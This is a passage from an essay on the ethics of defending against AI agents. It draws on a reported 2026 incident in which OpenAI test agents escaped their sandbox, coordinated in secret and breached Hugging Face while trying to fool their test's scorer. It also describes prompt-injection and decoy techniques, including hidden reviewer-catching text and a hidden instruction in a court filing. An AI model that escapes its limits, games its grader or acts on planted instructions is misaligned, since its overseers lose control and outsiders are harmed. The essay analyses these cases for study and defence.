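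### Defenders who neglected milder protections

The company may be partly to blame for having so few options. In all four cases the agent got in with a leaked password. Suppose the company knew about the leak for a month and did not change the password. By the time it notices the agent, halting the run may not be enough, because the agent has already copied the records to its operator's machine. The company might then be able to prevent their publication only by entering that machine.

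Philosophers discuss the same problem with the example of a man who can stop a murderer with either a Taser or a gun. If he destroys the Taser and then shoots the murderer, it seems wrong to call the shooting necessary just because the gun was his only remaining option. The same may be true if he expected the attack and left the Taser at home.

Schwartz (2020), in *Necessity Historically Considered*, argues that the necessity requirement applies from the moment there is a "solid presumption" that an attack will come. People who then fail to acquire or keep the least harmful means of defence may be unable to satisfy the requirement later, but they need not let themselves be killed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwartz distinguishes excessive harm, which is unnecessary but achieves something valuable, from wanton harm, which achieves nothing valuable. Shooting a would-be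 murderer in such a case is excessive, but the murder would be wanton, so the shooting can still be the lesser evil.

Jonas Haeg (2025), in *Necessity Over Time*, rejects this distinction. The encyclopedia reports two of his objections. The first is that third parties have no more reason to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence. The second is that a man who had destroyed his Taser would still be permitted to kill several murderers to save himself, although several deaths are not a lesser evil than one.

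Under Haeg's alternative, a defender's earlier choices matter only in defence against people who are not culpable. Against culpable attackers, only the options available at the time of the attack matter. Past neglect makes defence against non-culpable people harder to justify but does not rule it out.

On Haeg's view, the thief cannot complain that the company should have changed its password, just as a burglar cannot complain that a householder should have bought a better lock. The company may do whatever is now necessary and proportionate. The careful firm and the hijacked user can complain, because a new password would have spared them any interference. The company could probably still halt their agents, since this does them little harm. Entering their machines would be harder to justify, and the company should be willing to accept more disruption to its own business to avoid it.

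The easier the precaution would have been, the more the neglect should count. Changing a password takes a few minutes, whereas a small clinic may be unable to afford staff to watch its network all night. The company must also have had some reason to expect an attack, such as a known leak.

A careless user is harder to place in Haeg's scheme because she is somewhat culpable and also neglected an easy precaution. If she ignored a warning about hidden instructions and the company ignored a warning about its password, neither can make the other bear the whole loss. They could reasonably share the cost of the defence until someone finds the outsider.

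Haeg's distinction is also hard for the company to apply in advance, because it has to choose its protections before it knows whether a thief or a hijacked user will be behind the next agent. If it prepares only for thieves, it may have only harsh measures available when the operator turns out to be innocent.

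## Defending before knowing whose agent it is

A company under attack may not know whether a thief or a hijacked user is behind it. Hugging Face was in this position for about a week in July 2026. Its case is unusually well documented because the victim, the operator and outside investigators have all published accounts.

### A week without a suspect

The agents' recorded activity ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the reconstruction Schneier quotes. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used a freely downloadable model that had none. In fact, most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI itself had turned off some of the safeguards for a test.

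OpenAI had not realised that its own agents were involved. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misusing its research computers. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

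The server name correctly pointed to OpenAI, but it was weak evidence by itself. Hugging Face might have found the same name if a criminal had broken into OpenAI's systems and attacked from there.

### Whom a counter-attack could have hit

Much of the visible trail led to people who had nothing to do with the test. The agents found in a public dataset 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and shared them with one another. They stored data in someone else's account at a storage company and launched the attack from the machine Modal's customer was renting. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had accessed four outside accounts on four services. They had used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read the contents of the other two.

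Modal's customer would have looked especially guilty. Its machine was running a test of hacking ability related to the one OpenAI was using, so a defender who broke in would have found hacking exercises alongside the attacker's logs. In fact, the customer's only mistake was leaving its application open to anyone on the internet. This was careless, like leaving a credential in public, but it is hard to see how such carelessness could make someone liable to an attack on their computers. These people were closer to innocent shields than to attackers.

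A counter-attack might also have achieved little. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and Hugging Face found that they moved their control points between public services. Seizing the rented machine might have interrupted them only until they found another base. A defence must be likely enough to work to count as necessary, so this weakens the case for a counter-attack even without considering the harm to the customer.

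Hugging Face worked mainly on its own systems. Besides the repairs described earlier, it brought in outside investigators, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It also used language models to analyse the agents' recorded actions, which cut the analysis from days to hours. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules. Hugging Face then switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. A defender who cannot analyse its own logs quickly has weaker grounds for any further action it takes.

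During what it calls its "counter-intervention", Hugging Face went further and retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine that Modal's customer was renting. This was ordinary cooperation if the customer had agreed. But if nobody with authority over the machine had agreed, it was a form of hacking back, even if Hugging Face only copied an intruder's records. There would still be a good lesser-evil justification, because copying the logs probably did the customer very little harm and helped Hugging Face work out what the agents had done.

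### Whether OpenAI was careless or careful

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. As a precaution, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet, and could get software packages only through an internal service. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It had a better reason than the careless firm, which switched off its safeguards merely to save time. But with the filters off, the isolation was the main protection for outsiders, so any sign that it was failing was more serious.

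Several such signs appeared. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to agents in the test that were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service, and the next day investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and reported it to the software's maker. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

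In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that the people who handled the July compromise did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It calls the intrusion a "warning shot". The technical report concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but also attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

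Some of those events were predictable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI let some agents work on their tasks for far longer than its products allow. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside the test when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products. If these results hold up, precautions can greatly reduce the danger to strangers, so an operator who goes without them is harder to excuse.

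California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a much harsher view and regards the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If many of those incidents happened before July, it would be very hard to call the attack unforeseeable.

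An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point may show that the suit is unfair to OpenAI, but it does little to show that OpenAI was careful, because if every laboratory knows about the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

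Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that also escaped from an experiment. One difficulty for prosecutors is that OpenAI did not intend the break-in. Intent matters less to the ethics of defence, because reckless operators are liable even on Ferzan's demanding account.

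OpenAI looked like the careful firm when it designed the test, but by 7 July it looked more like the careless one. It knew that agents being tested for hacking ability had taken control of the service between them and the internet, and it restarted the test two days later without understanding how they had been working together. It did respond to the July compromise, which the careless firm would not have done. Most of the warnings also concerned its own computers rather than other people's.

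How much blame this deserves depends partly on whether a company knows whatever its employees know. If it does, OpenAI was probably reckless. If only the knowledge of those who approved the restart counts, OpenAI may have been merely negligent, in which case Ferzan's formula would not cover it. On McMahan's account, OpenAI would be liable to some defensive harm either way, because it knowingly ran agents that could be dangerous to outsiders.

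### How the attack looked from each side

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents but did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Over six days at OpenAI, they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

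Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents had already discovered how to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

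The agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness in each task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. These findings are limited because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out that it had.

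Hugging Face could see very little of this during the attack. It faced a large, coordinated operation that was collecting passwords and getting into private code and internal messaging. A criminal gang or a state-backed group might do the same before tampering with the models that Hugging Face's users download. Hugging Face later found no tampering with public models. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face engineer as saying that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out.

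The agents did harm, including copying private code, but Hugging Face could reasonably have feared much worse. A response proportionate to the feared harm might therefore have been excessive for the harm the agents were going to do.

### What the facts permit and what the evidence permits

Philosophers use two standards to judge choices made under uncertainty. An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense if it would be permissible for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if it would be permissible supposing things were as the person's evidence suggests, allowing for that evidence's uncertainty.

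The act that would in fact be best can differ from the act a person should choose on the evidence she has, even when nobody has made a mistake. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor can give a patient a drug that will certainly relieve the illness without curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should choose the drug that only brings relief, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

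A company may have a similar choice. Suppose it could stop a theft at once by disabling one of two outside machines, but one is the thief's, the other is a hospital's, and it cannot tell which is which. It could instead disconnect its own server and lose a day's business. Someone who knew which machine was the thief's would disable it. The company doesn't know, so it should disconnect its server, even though it can be sure that this is not the best option.

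Given all the facts, Hugging Face's best response was probably to phone OpenAI and ask it to stop the test. Nobody could blame Hugging Face for not doing this on 11 July, but the example shows why finding the operator can be part of the defence. If a call might end the attack, a defender who has time should look for someone to call before harming anyone. Publishing the incident and comparing evidence with another company helped to identify the operator within five days. This worked because OpenAI was willing to cooperate, whereas a thief would not have come forward.

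Evidence may justify a defender's choice even if the person harmed has lost no right. Modal's customer did not become liable just because an intruder made its machine look like the source of an attack. If Hugging Face had disabled the machine on good evidence, it might have acted reasonably but still wronged the customer, and would then have owed it compensation. The customer might also have been allowed to defend itself, as in Quong's case of the mistaken homeowner.

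Bolinger's defence of reasonable mistakes favours the defender more, but it depends on shared expectations about what counts as threatening behaviour. People share many such expectations about behaviour on a street, but far fewer about a company whose rented machine starts relaying an agent's traffic. It is therefore hard to argue that Modal's customer had accepted a fair share of the risk of mistakes.

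The theories of liability are also hard to apply when the operator is unknown. Suppose the agent copying the company's records is equally likely to belong to the thief or the careful firm. On McMahan's account, the company should accept some disruption to spare the careful firm, but not to spare the thief. A sensible policy is to use only measures the company could justify to the plausible operator who is least responsible for the threat, since accepting a short interruption is better than ruining an innocent firm's work.

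The drawback of this policy is that it gives thieves the benefit of the doubt, and they can easily hide their identity. But thieves have no right to this restraint, which exists to protect other people. The policy should give way as the stakes rise. A hospital that will lose control of its ventilators in five minutes cannot treat every unknown operator like the careful firm, because the hospital's patients are innocent too.

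Blocking or halting an agent requires much less evidence. A company can evict an agent from its own servers if it knows only that the agent has no right to be there. It has to identify the operator, or at least the owner of the machine, before it accesses anyone else's computer. Hugging Face knew it was under attack but not by whom, so it had enough evidence to defend its own systems but far too little to strike back.

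### Threats that are only apparent

In other cases the company is unsure whether it is under attack. For example, a customer forgets her password, and her agent tries six old ones in ten seconds. Or a researcher's agent downloads thousands of public pages in a night, much as a thief's agent might before a break-in. Neither operator threatens anyone's rights, and on almost every account of liability both keep all of their own.

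The exception is someone who creates the false appearance on purpose, like Ferzan's bluffer. Suppose a security consultant, hoping to win a contract, has an agent stage a realistic break-in without telling the company. He has little ground for complaint if the company halts the agent, even if the agent could never have copied anything.

Most misleading appearances lie somewhere between the bluff and the forgotten password. Suppose one operator's agent identifies itself, gives a contact address and respects the limits a website publishes, while another's poses as a human visitor and changes its network address whenever the site blocks it. If neither operator means any harm, neither agent is a threat. But the second operator has made the company more likely to mistake its agent for a threat and less able to correct the mistake, so it has a weaker complaint if the company wrongly halts the agent.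 Its concealment cannot justify much more than halting, because some people have good reasons to hide who they are, and hiding one's identity is much less serious than attacking someone.

The defender's own conduct also affects whether a mistake is reasonable. If a company could have checked in two minutes whether six failed passwords came from a known customer, it has a poor excuse for destroying her agent's work, but a better one for pausing the agent while it checks. The company should do more checking before it takes measures that would do more harm to an honest operator or be harder to reverse.

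### How often a good detector is wrong

Many companies will leave the first decision to an automatic detector. Even if the detector is nearly always right, most of the agents it acts against may be honest, because honest agents may far outnumber malicious ones.

Suppose 100,000 agents visit a company's website in a month, and 100 of them are hostile. The company's detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of hostile agents and 99 per cent of honest ones.

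- Of the 100 hostile agents, it flags 99.
- Of the 99,900 honest agents, it wrongly flags 1 per cent, which is 999.
- It therefore flags 1,098 agents in all, and 999 of them are honest. That is 91 per cent.

If the company interferes with every agent that the detector flags, about ten in every eleven interventions will hit an honest agent. The detector is right about 99 per cent of agents already known to be honest or hostile, but the chance that a flagged agent is hostile is only 9 per cent here.

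Whether this is acceptable depends on what the company does to the agents. Suppose each hostile agent would cause $10,000 of damage, so that stopping 99 of them saves $990,000. If halting a run costs an honest operator $30, innocent people lose about $30,000 in total. The company prevents 33 times as much harm and could afford to compensate them all. Halting therefore has a good chance of meeting the strict standard for harming people who are not liable. If the company instead entered each operator's machine and did $5,000 of damage there, honest operators would lose almost $5 million. The company could not justify this even if harm to innocent people counted no more than harm to itself.

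Interfering only when a second detector also flags the agent can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the company will catch about 98 of the hostile agents and wrongly interfere with about ten honest ones. The share of interventions that hit honest agents falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. But real detectors are rarely independent. If both react to unusually fast browsing, they will tend to be wrong about the same honest agents, and the second will prevent few of the first's mistakes.

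The detector's location also matters. Suppose the same 100 hostile agents reach a private server that only 100 honest agents have reason to use. The original detector would flag 99 hostile agents and one honest one, so only 1 per cent of interventions would hit an honest agent. A company therefore has much better grounds for interfering with an agent deep inside its network than with one on its public website. But even with a perfect detector, the company would not know whether the operator was a thief or a hijacking victim, or who owned the machine the agent came from.

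## Whether deceiving an agent is easier to justify than disabling it

A company that cannot tell a thief's agent from an honest one may prefer to mislead it rather than halt it. An honest agent that encounters a decoy usually loses a few seconds, whereas halting it could waste a day's work. But many people think that deceiving someone wrongs them even if they lose nothing, so deception may not be easier to justify, even when it harms the agent's operator less.

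### Whom the defender deceives

If an agent is only a tool, giving it false information doesn't wrong it, just as leaving a radio on in an empty house doesn't wrong a burglar's microphone. But the operator might have a complaint, because they may believe what the agent reports.

Some planted text gives the thief who operates the agent no false beliefs. If a context bomb halts the agent, the thief learns that the run has failed, which is true. The planted text is an order, not a statement, so it cannot be false. If the agent instead returns a list of fake passwords, the thief will believe they are real until he tries them.

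False information can also reach people the company never meant to mislead. Suppose the company shows agents it suspects a price of $90 for a product that it sells for $60. The careful firm's agent records the wrong price, the firm publishes it in a comparison table, and a shopper buys something worse elsewhere. The user whose agent was hijacked could suffer too. If planted text causes her agent to treat its work as finished, she may believe that it has paid her electricity bill when it hasn't.

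Even when it is talking to a machine, the company has to consider who will rely on the text and whether those people have lost their right not to be misled.

### The murderer at the door

In a 1797 essay, Kant held that if a murderer asks where your friend is hiding, you must answer truthfully, even if only a confident lie could save your friend. According to Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse", and it has scared more students off Kant's moral theory than any of his other works.

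Even this view permits the company some defences. Timmermann defines lying as asserting something one does not believe, so the company can refuse to answer the agent or set up an empty server, which asserts nothing. A file called "admin passwords" is more doubtful, because its name is a kind of statement. A strict Kantian might therefore allow an unlabelled decoy but not a labelled one. But the thief would draw the same conclusion from both, so it is hard to believe that he has a complaint about only one of them.

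The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave a less severe answer in a 2014 book. According to Simpson's review, which shares the book's title, *Speech Matters*, Shiffrin thinks lies are wrong because they misuse the means by which people reliably tell one another things, not because they deceive. When there is good reason to suspend the presumption that people are speaking truthfully, she calls the situation a "justified suspended context". In her view, you may give the murderer a false address, because telling him the real one would be cooperating in his crime. But you may not volunteer an elaborate false story, or pretend to help him while secretly working against him.

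On this view, a server may answer "no such file" when the thief's agent asks for customer records. Tracebit's fake security report, which labels the real targets as decoys, looks more like the elaborate story. A planted instruction disguised as a message from the thief is even closer to pretending to help.

Shiffrin defends the restriction by arguing that people in conflict need a way to negotiate an end to it, and that elaborate deception makes this harder. Simpson doubts that the damage is so severe. He argues that if a community can rebuild relations with violent people, it can surely rebuild them with people who tricked a murderer. He suggests that we have a reason not to trick murderers, but that an emergency can override it.

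Simpson's objection is convincing for a single trick played on a thief, but Shiffrin's argument is stronger for messages that honest operators need to trust. People need to be able to warn a firm that its agent is attacking strangers, and a firm that has received several forged security warnings may ignore a real one. During the Hugging Face intrusion, a genuine warning to OpenAI might have ended the attack. The defending company therefore has a reason not to forge such warnings, even against a thief, if another trick would work as well.

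### Whether someone liable to be stopped is liable to be used

Undercover police officers deceive people, and philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs the people deceived. On a "dirty hands" view, it does, but for the sake of a necessary good. Christopher Nathan defends a rival view, that people can make themselves liable to deception and manipulation through their own conduct, much as an attacker becomes liable to force. *Policing, undercover policing and 'dirty hands'* argues that a version of the dirty hands view survives Nathan's criticism, and extends this conclusion to routine police work such as arrest and detention.

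If the dirty-hands view is right about arrests as well as lies, it does not show that deception is especially hard to justify. The view would also give the thief a complaint against a company that sent his agent to an empty server. Most people would find that complaint absurd, which favours the liability view, at least for thieves. The careful firm is a harder case. Its agent is a threat, so on some accounts the firm is liable to have the run halted, but the firm has not deceived anyone or set out to harm anyone.

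Someone who is liable to one defence may not be liable to another that does the same amount of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kerah Gordon-Solmon the view that people are liable to harm "brought about in a certain way", and not simply to a certain amount of it. McMahan's work suggests one way to develop this idea, on which an attacker might be liable to a large harm that stops him from posing a threat, but only to a smaller one that involves using him as a means. Others might reply that once someone is liable to a harm, it does not matter how the defender causes it.

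Suppose halting the careful firm's agent would cost the firm $3,000. The company could instead plant an instruction that makes the agent hand over the firm's business plans, which would cost the firm $300. The company should plant the instruction if only the amount mattered, but doing so would use the firm as a means, in Quong's sense, and halting the agent would not. The firm could reasonably object to the planted instruction while accepting the larger loss from a halt.

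People who deliberately attack someone seem to have less protection against being used. In a case the encyclopedia adapts from Victor Tadros, two people each hire a hit man to kill the same victim. Both gunmen arrive at once, and the victim can survive only by using each client as a shield against the other client's gunman. Forbidding this seems very counter-intuitive, even though each client dies to stop a threat the other created. By the same reasoning, the thief might be liable to having his agent used to report on a second gang attacking the company. The case does little to show that a careful firm is liable to the same treatment, because both clients are trying to commit murder.

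Many deceptions do not use the operator. A defender who sets a decoy to keep an agent away from the real records would be best off if the operator never sent an agent. A lie designed to extract the operator's secrets does use the operator, because it works only if the operator has secrets and an agent that can reach them. That lie therefore needs a stronger justification than the decoy, even if both are equally false.

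### From silence to planted instructions

**Withholding information** needs almost no justification. A company does not owe an intruder a map of its network, and it may hide the real location of its records from anyone who has no legitimate reason to access them. The main exception is information that an innocent operator needs. If the company discovers that the user's hijacked agent is attacking it and can easily tell her, keeping quiet to study the attack would leave her exposed for the company's benefit.

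**Leaving a decoy** is also easy to justify if it is placed where honest agents have no reason to go. An intruder has no right to find real passwords on a server it broke into. Decoys are harder to justify when they attract agents that would otherwise have done nothing wrong. A company that put a file named "free contact list" on its public website could hardly accuse the careful firm's agent of theft for downloading it.

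Ferzan's work on provocation applies to such lures. The encyclopedia describes a man who insults a rival's mother so that the rival will try to punch him and give him an excuse to punch back. Ferzan thinks the man loses his right to defend himself against the attack he predicted, though he may still resist a worse one. Jonas Haeg thinks the man's rights weaken only if he could foresee that the insult would undermine his rival's self-control. Similarly, if a company lures an agent to get an excuse for entering its operator's machines, then on Ferzan's view it could not use the predicted intrusion as that excuse. Haeg's view might be more favourable to the company, since a tempting file does not affect the operator's self-control. Neither view helps the thief much if his agent was already inside the server when it found the decoy.

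Stating a falsehood is harder to justify than leaving a decoy when honest people might rely on the statement. The false price of $90 will probably mislead only an intruder if the company sends it to an agent deep inside its private network. On a public page, it could also mislead the firm that runs the agent, that firm's customers and anyone who reads its comparison table. The company needs to consider the operator's loss before halting an agent or lying to it, but before lying it also needs to consider who else might rely on the false statement.

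**Turning the agent against its operator** needs the strongest justification of the four. The operator gave the agent passwords, files and authority, which the company can use by planting an instruction. This is like sending a courier a forged letter from her employer telling her to open the bag and read out its contents. The company may have said very little that is false, but it has taken control of an agent that the operator had good reason to trust.

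The closest comparison is with spying. Fabre, writing on the ethics of espionage, discusses human agents who deceive people about their intentions or aims, and cites the 1907 Hague Regulations, which define a spy as someone who seeks information "clandestinely or under false pretenses". An instruction that makes an AI agent reveal its operator's plans fits this description well. Spying on the thief could be justified if it helped the company recover the records. It is difficult to justify spying on the careful firm if the company could have phoned the firm instead.

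A context bomb is also a planted instruction, but it only halts the agent, so the company should judge it like any other way of halting a run. Deception therefore has no fixed place between blocking and disabling. A well-placed decoy is easier to justify than halting an honest operator's agent, because it usually harms the operator less and doesn't use anyone. Redirecting the agent to spy on its operator is harder to justify than halting it, even when the operator would lose less money.

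### The maze for crawlers

The examples so far involve agents that have broken into a system. Many agents that people want to mislead have not done so, and it is less obvious that deceiving them counts as defence.

Crawlers are programs that visit web pages and copy them, often to train AI models. Website owners can publish a request that crawlers stay away, but nothing forces a crawler to comply. In March 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, introduced a trap for crawlers that ignore the request. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes the trap as a set of linked, AI-generated pages convincing enough for a crawler to keep reading. The links are invisible to human visitors, and only suspected crawlers receive them. The crawler wastes time and computing power, and Cloudflare learns to recognise it, since no person would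 go four links deep into these pages.

It is unclear whether the crawler threatens a right. It uses some of the site's computing capacity and may take writing that the owner does not want used for training. But copying a public page is much less serious than stealing a customer's records, and people disagree about whether training on it violates the writer's rights. The owner may stop serving the crawler without settling that dispute. If she may refuse it the real pages, it is hard to see why she should not be allowed to give it irrelevant ones.

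Cloudflare sends crawlers into a maze instead of simply blocking them because, it says, a blocked operator notices and changes its methods. If that is right, the maze meets the necessity requirement better than a block would. Wasting the crawler's computing power is also part of the defence as long as it keeps the crawler away from real pages. It would become sabotage if, once the pages were safe, the site's owner kept the crawler busy merely to run up its operator's bill.

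Two features make the maze unusually easy to justify. Cloudflare says it keeps the generated pages factual to avoid spreading misinformation, so the crawler's operator is wrong only about where the text came from. Filling the maze with false medical advice would be much worse, because a model trained on it might repeat the advice to patients. The operator can also avoid the maze, since crawlers that respect the request to stay away will safely ignore the links, according to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation, updated in August 2026.

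According to the same documentation, Cloudflare records the details of trapped crawlers, and all customers who choose to block AI bots can benefit from these records. A trap that catches an honest program by mistake could therefore shut it out of many websites instead of one.

### Hidden text for reviewers and judges

In 2026, organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used planted instructions to catch reviewers who had broken a promise not to use language models. Some reviewers worked under a policy that banned the models entirely, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their own prose. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

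In the test described in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added text to the paper, invisible to an ordinary reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained the right pair was very unlikely to be a coincidence. People checked every flagged review, partly to make sure the reviewer was not just pointing out the hidden text.

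The test flagged 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers. They later calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review by someone under the ban.

No reviewer had broken into anything, but a right was at stake because the authors had submitted their work on the understanding that certain reviewers would not use a language model, and those reviewers had agreed. The hidden text turned the reviewer's own tool against him, which normally needs a strong justification. It had one here, because the reviewer had accepted the rule and the instruction only revealed that he had broken it. It did not tell the model to praise or criticise the paper, or to send the organisers anything else from his computer.

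Removing the reviews protected the authors whose papers had been reviewed. Rejecting the reviewers' own papers was closer to punishment, and it also affected any co-authors who knew nothing about the reviews. Whether that penalty was justified depends on the conference's rules and on whether the co-authors had a fair chance to know about them, not just on the hidden text.

Such tests can also harm honest people. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, put similar text in the papers they sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found the text after converting a paper into a Word document. He assumed that the authors had planted it to get a good review and rejected the paper, but withdrew the rejection after finding the same kind of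 text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without realising it, though the organisers told anyone who contacted them not to penalise the authors.

Auer also thinks that treating reviewers as suspects "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test, says that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews. Majority support does not answer Auer's complaint, but openness partly does. The ICML method was publicly known for almost the entire review period and still caught hundreds of people. A conference can therefore warn reviewers and authors that it uses hidden text without revealing the phrases. Such a warning would also have protected the authors Auer suspected.

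Auer's suspicion was reasonable because some authors had hidden instructions asking for favourable reviews. In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer, tried something similar by putting instructions in tiny white text in a court filing. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes his instruction that any AI model make sure its output "agrees with the presented filing". A court employee noticed unusual white space in the document.

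Elliott called this an "audit" of whether the court was using AI. Even if litigants have a right to know when a court uses AI to assess their case, Elliott could have checked by asking the model to include a harmless phrase, as the ICML organisers did. Elliott instead asked for a favourable result. That was an attempt to corrupt a decision rather than a defence, and it would have been unfair to the company on the other side whether or not the court had done anything wrong.

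Judge Walter Spader objected mainly to the secrecy. A litigant's arguments to a court should be open to the other side, and Spader compared the hidden text to having an automated agent communicate secretly with a juror. The court did not use AI to review filings, but he held that this did not excuse the attempt. The penalty was mild, and according to Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, Spader barred Elliott from filing electronically and required paper filings delivered in person. Ward also describes a Brazilian case from earlier in the year, in which two lawyers hid text telling an AI to contest their petition "only superficially".

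### A shopping agent at Amazon

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity involves an agent whose user is entitled to shop on Amazon. The assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can find and buy products in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon put up a technical barrier against it on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's complaint, which alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to get around the barrier, and that Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

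A federal judge sided with Amazon in March 2026, finding it likely that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). An appeals court paused her order within days and threw it out on 4 August. The appeals judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" and held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

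The ruling covers only federal and Californian computer-crime laws. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, including tort law, and they said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The case has gone back to the lower court.

The moral question is also separate from whether anyone committed a computer crime. A shop may turn away a personal shopper who has broken no law, and Amazon plausibly has a similar right to decide what software uses its servers. Amazon also says that the assistant endangers customers' data and strains its advertising systems, because Amazon has to identify automated traffic before billing advertisers. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Amazon spent well over $5,000 on its response, including staff time building tools to block Comet. Perplexity calls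 the lawsuit a "bully tactic". Even if Amazon is right about all this, the obvious remedy is to keep the assistant out.

Misleading the assistant would be much harder to justify because it could harm or mislead the customer. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives directions in return. Suppose Amazon put faint text on a page telling the assistant to choose a more expensive kettle. Perplexity would receive the text in a screenshot and direct the customer's computer to buy that kettle, and the customer would pay for it. That would be sabotage, and probably fraud. A false notice that the kettle was out of stock would be less serious, but it would still mislead a customer whom Amazon owes honest information.

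Amazon has a better case for a harmless test that reveals whether an agent is shopping, because a shop cannot exercise a right to turn agents away if they pass as people. Perplexity compares its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in an address at the checkout and which nobody expects to announce itself, but a program that chooses the goods does more than fill in a form. If the test only led Amazon to refuse service, the customer would lose no more than some convenience.

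### What honest agents would lose

The harm these defences do to honest operators depends on how many websites adopt them, though each can look harmless alone. Suppose an assistant reads 20 pages to answer a question, and one page in 500 contains text meant to mislead agents. If the pages are independent, about 4 per cent of its answers will draw on at least one such page. If one page in 50 contains such text, the figure rises to 33 per cent. The assistant could check every claim against other sources, but its user would pay for the extra work.

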